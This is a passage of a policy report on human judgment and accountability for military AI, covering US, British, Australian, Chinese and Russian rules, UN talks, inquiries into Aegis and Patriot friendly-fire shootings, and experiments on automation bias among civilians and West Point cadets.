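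The memorandum offers some clues to what the revision may contain. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Here "deliberate" describes the decision to acquire a system, which is only the first decision a person has to make. The memorandum also requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what it does and take corrective action, but it does not mention human judgment over the use of force.

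The memorandum's section on accountability is also narrower than its title suggests. Commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. A separate provision requires AI to operate within the law, including the law on attacks, but the memorandum does not specify which officer is accountable if an AI-assisted strike hits the wrong building.

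Trump also rescinded his predecessor's memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance, which included a 2024 framework that barred agencies from removing people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Supporters of the revision can argue that rules written in 2023 predate much of the AI that armed forces now use. NOTUS quoted Republican senator Mike Rounds as expecting any policy on this technology to be out of date within six months. Michael Horowitz, who led the previous revision under President Biden, was not especially worried about another because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

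Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, was more concerned. In a letter to Hegseth, he warned that shorter testing or less human judgment could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians in allied countries (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). He asked whether allies knew which autonomous weapons US forces were moving through their territory, and whether enemies might deliberately provoke an incident to turn a host country against American bases. These questions matter to commanders because a weapon reliable enough to win a battle can still make errors that lead a host country to deny a force access to its airfield.

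### When a supplier sets the limit

Part of the memorandum responds to a dispute with Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Freedberg (2026) reports in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that the administration then began cancelling the company's federal contracts and labelled it a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in two lawsuits.

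Under the new memorandum, contracts must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without government approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Freedberg there was "absolutely no question" that this came from the dispute.

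The Pentagon has a good reason to object to a supplier's off switch. If a company could disable a drone's software halfway through a mission, someone outside the chain of command would be making a military decision without answering for the soldiers it affected. Refusing to supply software for a particular use is different, because the commander knows about the limit before the mission and can choose another system. The company may also know better than anyone how often its model fails.

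Even so, a contract is a weak safeguard, since it lasts only as long as the armed forces need that supplier. The administration soon began switching to other companies' models. According to the Lieber Institute, OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon referred to the department's existing requirements for human control, so the content of those requirements matters more.

### What Congress may put into law

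A statute would bind the Pentagon until Congress changed it. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed one in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence policy bill. Much of the wording came from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee also took substantial parts of the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June.

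The committee's draft kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Liang, it would require systems to

- allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or stop them
- have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control
- give the people in control enough data to monitor them
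- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

The record-keeping requirement would give courts the automatic logs they need to judge what a commander could have foreseen. The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that units could learn from one another's incidents.

Supervision would be harder to guarantee for weapons that lose their radio link. Requiring that they be supervisable for the whole flight would rule out many long-range autonomous weapons, but requiring it only while the link worked would have much less effect.

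NOTUS observed that the draft bill does not describe what human judgment would look like. It lists what the machine must provide, but not what the person must know or how long they must think. An officer with live data, a manual override and twenty seconds per target might meet the bill's requirements without deliberating.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI, but would have banned using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also gave more work to the office that independently tests weapons, while the Pentagon's budget request would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Such a cut could leave the office without enough staff to do the required testing.

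In June the House of Representatives' armed services committee instructed the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive, but gave it more freedom over the result.

None of this was law by 8 December 2026. A Senate vote on whether to take up the bill had failed by 50 votes to 46 in July (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published a negotiated text and the House released its own version, but differences remained between them (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). The contents list of the House text includes a section on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The requirements on human judgment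 described here come from the Senate committee's June draft, which negotiators were free to change.

In the previous year's defence act, Congress required the defence secretary to give notice of waivers under Directive 3000.09, which let the Pentagon skip a senior review. The requirement is recorded in *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The Pentagon can still use these waivers.

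### Named officers in Britain and Australia

Britain's main rules on military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. They cover AI throughout the ministry and the armed forces, including software that only gives advice. This avoids the gap in the American directive, which leaves out systems that are not weapons.

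JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One requires the ministry to establish clearly who is responsible for an AI system and how they control it from design to retirement. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, who oversees projects' compliance with the principles.

Britain's 2022 policy rejects systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement could mean supervising the system live or setting its operating limits beforehand. The policy therefore accepts advance authorisation, much as the American directive does, and neither government has promised that a person will look at every target.

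Australia's defence rules are more specific about who is accountable. They require a named Accountable Officer for each AI function, and that officer cannot transfer accountability to the technology. An investigator should therefore be able to identify the officer without first working out which department bought, trained or approved the software. The officer also has a personal reason to ask about the software's faults before accepting it.

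However, naming an Accountable Officer does not give that person control. Suppose one officer is accountable for a target-recognition function across the fleet, and a captain uses it in a crowded strait against the manual's advice. The Accountable Officer may never hear about the mission, and the captain may know nothing about how engineers tested the function. The Accountable Officer should explain why the function was fit for service and what warnings its users received, and the captain should explain the decision to use it there.

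The same division of responsibility would help the Australian officer who had ninety seconds to approve a strike. Someone else would have to answer for accepting the ally's model and for its known error rate, and the officer would answer only for what a careful person could have noticed in that time. Without that division, an accountability rule could formalize the moral crumple zone.

### What China and Russia have said

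China supports a ban on some autonomous weapons but defines them very narrowly. Its 2022 working paper for the UN expert group lists five features of an "unacceptable" weapon: it is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. An "acceptable" weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control and people can suspend it at any time.

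If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the ban covers only weapons that few armed forces would want. A drone swarm that hunted vehicles without approval would escape the ban if its operator could recall it. China's category of acceptable weapons is stricter in one respect, because it seems to exclude any drone that can no longer receive an order to stop. Many weapons fit neither category. For example, a drone that attacks only radars and cannot be recalled is neither indiscriminate nor always under human control.

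Russia opposes new binding rules. In its papers for the expert group, it has argued that existing law is enough and that each state should decide for itself how to keep control of its weapons. The methods it lists include more reliable systems, limits on targets, time and area, and the ability of a person to intervene. In December 2024, Russia was one of three states that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution calling for further talks on autonomous weapons, which 166 states supported.

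Russia is more direct than China about who is responsible. It places responsibility on the official who gives the system its mission and orders its use. This comes close to the idea of deliberate action because it identifies a person and a moment. But Russia does not specify what the official must know. Under this rule, someone who orders an attack with a weapon that nobody has properly tested would be just as responsible as someone who had read every trial report. The rule would help a court assign blame after an attack but would do little to prevent it.

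### The United Nations text

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's expert group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, with help from the United States. Under one, people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Under another, forces should operate such weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.

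In 2026 the group worked on a longer draft covering human judgement, control and responsible command. The most contested phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the Lieber Institute, more than 70 states at the March session supported a binding standard along these lines, and many wanted it to apply from a weapon's design to its use. Drafts from the previous year had listed practical measures such as limits on target types and on an operation's duration, area and scale.

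The American delegation refused the word "control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". An officer who has eight seconds to approve a strike could meet the American standard by honestly believing the software's description of the target, since that is judgement in good faith and perhaps all the care that eight seconds permit. Requiring control would add the question of whether the officer could actually check the target or stop the attack. If not, the fault may lie with whoever set up the process, and that person could escape notice under the American wording.

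US diplomats defended their position by arguing that existing law already demands human judgement about who is a lawful target, how much civilian harm is acceptable and what precautions are feasible. They said fixed standards could weaken armed forces whose enemies ignore those standards. They also said people are already accountable, since commanders set the limits of a mission, operators monitor it and lawyers review the weapon.

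The first argument is right about the duties but doesn't settle the dispute. Lawyers who accept Article 57 still disagree about whether each engagement is a separate attack and whether a machine may verify the target. A new text could settle those points. The second argument would be stronger if the proposed standard were rigid. The Lieber Institute article suggests that a strict rule could force operators to steer weapons by hand, but "context-appropriate" control would allow automatic fire against missiles on the open sea and require more human control in a town. The third argument is weak because a list of everyone involved does not show that any one of them knew enough to be held responsible for the attack.

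Opponents have a better case on enforcement. Outsiders usually cannot tell from wreckage whether a person approved a strike. A government could sign the treaty and secretly change the software's settings, while a more honest rival gave up a useful weapon. Supporters can reply that many rules of war are hard to verify, and that a treaty would still shape training, design and the advice military lawyers give.

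Supporters also point out that national policies can change quickly. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, argued that the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits showed the department was unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards. That inference goes too far, since refusing a supplier's limits does not by itself remove the department's own limits. But the order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 shows that a government can easily reopen a policy its diplomats cite abroad.

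At the convention's review conference in November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument but did not commit themselves to a treaty. Campaigners who had hoped for binding rules by 2026 did not get them. The new wording still goes further than the expert group's task since 2023, which was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind it would be. The result could still be a binding protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. The convention works by consensus, so any party, including Russia or the United States, can block a text.

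### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

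The written Chinese phrase concerns AI in general and imposes no specific duty on commanders. Bessent's version is about military decisions, but "involved" is a weak word. It covers an analyst who asks a program for a list of targets and an officer who approves the list without reading it.

The two governments have been more precise before. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. That statement was not a treaty either, but it specified one decision and who should make it, so each government could at least compare the other's conduct with its words. A spoken summary of an agreement on every military use of AI is too imprecise for anyone to make that comparison.

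### Whether anyone can check

Official documents are good evidence of the duties that governments say they accept. They can also reveal missing duties. For example, Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum time that an officer must spend on a target. The documents cannot show whether officers follow the rules in a busy headquarters, or whether senior reviewers ever reject a weapon.

In 2023 Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through the department's review of autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of a weapon's weaknesses could help an enemy. But the department could publish how many weapons it had reviewed, how many it had rejected or sent back, and how many had received a waiver, without naming any of them. If the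 figures showed that reviewers had approved all of 40 weapons at the first attempt, Congress would have reason to ask how thorough the reviews were.

Even those figures would cover a system only until it is fielded. Learning what happens afterwards requires comparing the written procedure with what a crew saw, knew and did. Military accident investigators have done this for automated air defences, sometimes second by second.

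## What inquiries into automated air defence accidents found

Armed forces have let air defences fire automatically for decades because an incoming missile can leave a crew less than a minute to respond. Accidents with these weapons therefore provide the longest record of how commanders manage automated platforms. The best-documented accidents involve two American systems, Aegis and Patriot. Aegis connects a warship's radar, displays and missiles. Patriot is a land-based battery that shoots down aircraft and missiles.

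### How Aegis and Patriot get permission to fire

Hawley worked on Patriot as a psychologist for more than 35 years, much of that time for the US Army. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer supports the engagement but cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

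Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched it on during the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for step-by-step human control. According to Hawley, the Army trusted the automatic mode too much after the war, then reduced its crews' training and experience.

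Aegis crews can handle an engagement manually or enter rules, known as doctrine statements, beforehand. A rule specifies what the system should do with a track (an object the radar is following) that meets criteria such as speed, height and direction. Depending on the rule, the system may alert the crew, prepare an engagement for approval or fire by itself. A crew that enters a rule for automatic fire is authorising those engagements in advance.

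Higher commanders can narrow or widen this permission. Under "weapons hold", American air defence crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Crews identify aircraft partly with identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically with a code. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile, or it may be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

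### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air passenger jet took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The Vincennes shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. Investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

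| Time (GMT) | What the aircraft was doing | What happened on the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Climbing through 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away | Radar detects it during the gun battle |
| 06:50 | Sending an IFF code of a type that airliners use | An operator picks up one military code and announces an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 nautical miles away | The captain gets permission to fire at 20 miles if it ignores warnings |
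| 06:52 | Climbing through 10,000 feet | It passes the 20-mile point and the captain holds fire |
| 06:53:45 | 15 nautical miles away, still climbing | Soon afterwards, an officer or sailor tracking it reports that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 10 nautical miles away, still climbing | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | At 13,500 feet, 8 nautical miles away | Two missiles hit it |

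The false F-14 label probably came from a different aircraft. The operator had aimed the IFF equipment at the area around the airport, and it did not automatically follow the airliner as it moved away. Unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The military code never appeared again, but most of the team believed they were tracking a fighter. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight.

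The altitude error is harder to explain, because the man who reported that the aircraft was descending had a console that would have shown it climbing. He repeated the report at every opportunity and ended up yelling. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress rejects information that doesn't fit their expectations. The captain's main air defence adviser could have checked the altitude on his own console but did not. He told investigators, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

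Earlier decisions had made these mistakes more dangerous. Headquarters had directed crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had a hostile label before anyone examined it. The ship's large screens could not show live altitude. The captain, Will Rogers, had moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in a post that should have provided a second check.

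Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, but spent most of that time on the gunboats. He made the decision to fire in less than a minute. Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude report influenced him. General George Crist, who led US forces in the region, thought the final report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably made no difference, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings.

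Both officers concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that no officer or sailor faced discipline. Another released copy of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows that Crist had issued one administrative censure, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, told him to withdraw it.

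The inquiry found that Aegis measured the airliner's position, height and course correctly, and that the crew misread this data rather than distrusting a conclusion the machine had reached. Crowe wrote that the system's makers had never advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. Some later writers have nevertheless used the case as an example of people overruling a correct machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI advice, states, contrary to the inquiry, that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected this.

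Rogers's decision was deliberate in most respects. He had the authority to fire, knew he was ordering an attack on an aircraft, and could explain why. He had held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals that would confirm the aircraft was a fighter. But he did not know it was climbing, although his adviser could have found out at a glance. A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the passengers, because the captain approved the shot.

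The tapes also contradicted Crowe's first public account, which was that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor. They showed that it was climbing, at a lower speed and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. If investigators had relied on the crew's memories, they might have wrongly concluded that the airliner dived and blamed its pilot.

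### The Patriot that took a Tornado for a missile

The Vincennes crew misread their data, whereas in Kuwait on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software misidentified a British Tornado. The aircraft was descending towards its base when the battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the crew. They queried the track by IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

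The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board, which identified eight contributory factors. Patriot classified missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, using criteria broad enough to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The Tornado's path met these criteria as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had.

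The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because it lost power, and the cockpit gave no warning. The battery could check the encrypted code that the Tornado was failing to send, but nobody had loaded the simpler code that all coalition aircraft also used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another unit. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning without full contact with the battery's headquarters. A better picture of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

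The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on general threats and included little on false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew's decision consisted largely of accepting the system's label. Other people had chosen the broad criteria behind that label, sent the battery to war without its communications equipment and taught the crew to trust the screen. These choices matter more than the crew's one-minute decision in determining who should answer for the deaths. US Central Command's investigation found no negligence by the crew, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command's public statement attributed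 the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder, which is only one of the British board's eight factors.

### An order to get ready that fired a missile

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

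On 2 April 2003, a battery near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The command centre above it also classified the track as a missile, and a second battery closer to the front detected the same apparent missile. Each report made the other units more confident, according to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). There was no Iraqi missile, and a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier.

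Accounts differ on how the launch happened. According to Central Command's summary, the operators mistook the jet for a missile and the command centre ordered two launches. Hawley writes that radar interference had created a false track, and that the tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The director wanted only to prepare the launchers, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a missile and found White's aircraft.

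If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. The standby arrangement was supposed to add a human decision, but the switch that made a launcher ready also permitted it to shoot. A force can avoid this by having separate controls for preparing a weapon and authorising its use. In Central Command's version, someone did decide to fire, but relied on reports that seemed to confirm each other. If interference had misled both batteries, their agreement was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

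The inquiry also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. He thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command's spokeswoman later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

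### Why trusting Patriot was a poor rule

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board concluded that operating Patriot in a "largely automatic" way, with crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not skies full of friendly aircraft.

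Patriots shot down a friendly aircraft on about one sortie in 20,000. But Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, and 2 of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. When real missiles are so rare, even a system that seldom makes mistakes can produce a large share of false targets. A crew told only that the software is highly reliable could not work this out, because they would also need to know how many friendly aircraft were flying nearby.

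One argument for firing anyway rests on a comparison in course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004): failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, while mistakenly shooting down an aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. That reasoning is strongest for a ballistic missile that may carry chemical weapons towards a city. It does not fit the Tornado case, because an anti-radiation missile would mainly have threatened the battery itself. Commanders could have kept automatic fire for ballistic missiles and required more checks before engaging anything else.

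An Army briefing in 2003 recommended that crews operate Patriot manually and avoid working as isolated units, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing also acknowledged that identification had often failed in earlier exercises. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, went further and barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot was protecting.

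Hawley attributes the accidents mainly to how the Army used and staffed the system. He had warned about the same problems in his 1992 paper, including operators who have almost nothing to do for hours and then must understand a crisis within a minute. The general who asked for his help in 2004 described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In his experience, officials considered a system under human control if someone was sitting at the console. He argues that with a poorly trained crew, such a system is in practice fully automatic.

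The Army later taught crews to question Patriot's classifications and increased oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

### The Gettysburg and two returning jets

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. American jets had just attacked the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, who responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected. The Gettysburg's crew identified a returning US Navy F/A-18 as a Houthi anti-ship missile and fired at it. The jet's two aviators ejected and survived. About a minute later, the ship fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The crew had also targeted a third.

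Several systems that should have identified the jets were faulty. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, but the people on watch did not know it was not working. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage to let its helicopter land, and restored full coverage only shortly before the shootings. A radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The jets appeared on the Gettysburg's displays as "unknown", and crew members believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

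Then a pilot radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. A faster order could not have saved the first jet and might have come too late for the second, but it would have mattered if the crew had fired at the third.

Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", as quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The captain had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him recover. The investigators also concluded that he had been able to understand and reduce both the equipment faults and the crew's lack of proficiency. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, though it was responsible for the group's air defence, and it had not taken part in planning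 that day's attack. U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

The Navy relieved Captain Justin Hodges in January 2025. It said it had taken action against all the operators involved but withheld the details. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted he had failed to assess the total risk created by the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency. The Navy also discovered that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships across the fleet, and said it had spent more than $55 million since the shooting to correct Aegis faults.

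Wikoff's admission is unusual because it concerns a failure by people who had days or weeks to think. Hodges should have known that his ship could not reliably recognise friendly aircraft, and could then have demanded more evidence before firing. But officers above him had sent the ship into combat with known faults and little practice alongside the aircraft it was protecting.

### Who decided and who answered for it

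People decided to fire aboard the Vincennes and the Gettysburg and in the Tornado shooting, but human approval failed for a different reason each time. Only the 2003 F/A-18 shooting may have happened without a human decision. The Vincennes crew needed displays that made spoken reports easy to check. Narrower classification rules might have saved the Tornado's crew. The Gettysburg's watch team needed to know that its IFF was broken. An extra approval step would not have corrected any of these problems unless the person approving had separate information.

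A captain can find out which identification systems are working before the ship enters a dangerous area. If some are faulty, the captain can restrict automatic fire, require a second source of identification or ask to delay the mission. The crew has time for perhaps one check in the final minute, so they must already know which one to make.

Rogers faced no discipline after 290 people died, while Hodges lost his command after an accident that caused no serious injuries. This disparity is hard to reconcile with the Navy's tradition of holding captains absolutely responsible, which Pyle expects to extend to machines. One explanation from the inquiries is that senior officers thought Rogers had made a reasonable decision with bad information, whereas investigators thought Hodges could have discovered the faults. Politics may also have influenced the 1988 decision, since blaming Rogers would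 have weakened the American case that Iran was mostly responsible. The published findings on the 2003 shootings report no discipline for the people who set Patriot's classification criteria or approved its training.

### What accident inquiries cannot measure

Inquiries start from failures, so they cannot show how often people using automated defences make good decisions. The Houthis tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times before the Gettysburg accident, and crews presumably prevented many disasters that never led to a public report. Inquiries also leave out near misses. Hawley mentions stories of close calls with Patriot in 1991, but nobody has published a reliable count.

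The armed services also investigated themselves. Crowe had given the public a wrong account of the Iran Air shooting before he reviewed the inquiry that corrected it. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death, and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. The British board had a motive to look for causes beyond the Tornado's transponder, because the dead airmen were British. Even so, its findings are more useful than the American statement on that shooting because they explain how the system's settings, the crew's training and the fault in the aircraft combined.

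More recent incidents have not yet produced comparable evidence. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* pointed to a fighter pilot, not an automated battery. The same month, an explosion damaged homes in Bahrain. *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, by Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that a US-operated Patriot interceptor had passed over the neighbourhood, but this was an outside analysis without access to the crew or the battery's data. On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Toropin (2026), *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reported that the investigation was still open two days later. The Pentagon announced that it would now call such events "incorrect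 targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

Aegis and the Patriot of 2003 also differ from newer AI in how they classify objects. Their engineers wrote explicit rules, so the British board could examine the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and conclude that they were too broad. A system that learns from examples may have no such rule to examine, so tests on thousands of similar flight paths might show only the conditions in which it fails. The human problems are more likely to recur with newer AI, because a hurried operator sees the same wrong label whether it came from a written rule or a trained model. Experiments can measure how often operators accept such labels, because researchers can give many people the same advice and know in advance when it is wrong.

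## Experiments and surveys on how people use machine advice

The record of an officer's approval looks the same whether the officer examined the machine's recommendation carefully or barely read it. To tell the two apart, researchers usually ask people for an answer, show them advice that may be wrong, and see whether they change their answers.

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Psychologists also study the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. An officer who always accepts or always rejects a machine's recommendations is not deliberating.

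### An aircraft test in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by comparing the shape of their wings and tails with a guide. (Horowitz led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.) After five practice rounds, participants completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right.

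Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfident beginners, who know enough to think they understand AI but not enough to recognise its limits. If officers behave the same way, a brief introduction to AI could make them trust it more without helping them find its mistakes.

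But switching may have been sensible, because the advice was often right and participants were poor at the task themselves. They identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The experiment therefore shows how much advice influences people, but is weaker evidence that they trust it too much.

### The same test at West Point

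*What is Human in Judgment?* reports a repeat of the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants, all aged 25 or under with some university education. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both percentages seem to be calculated from a total that includes rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. On either calculation, cadets made this mistake less than half as often as civilians.

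The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference, but the comparison cannot show this. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right and civilians only 52 per cent, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for such a large gap in skill. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more common. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and none was yet a commissioned officer.

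The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44 per cent for cadets and 45 per cent for civilians. This is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because the count seems to include people who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, very close to the total of about 524 easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 experimental conditions). A count of disagreements alone should have been much lower.

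### Advice about whether to kill

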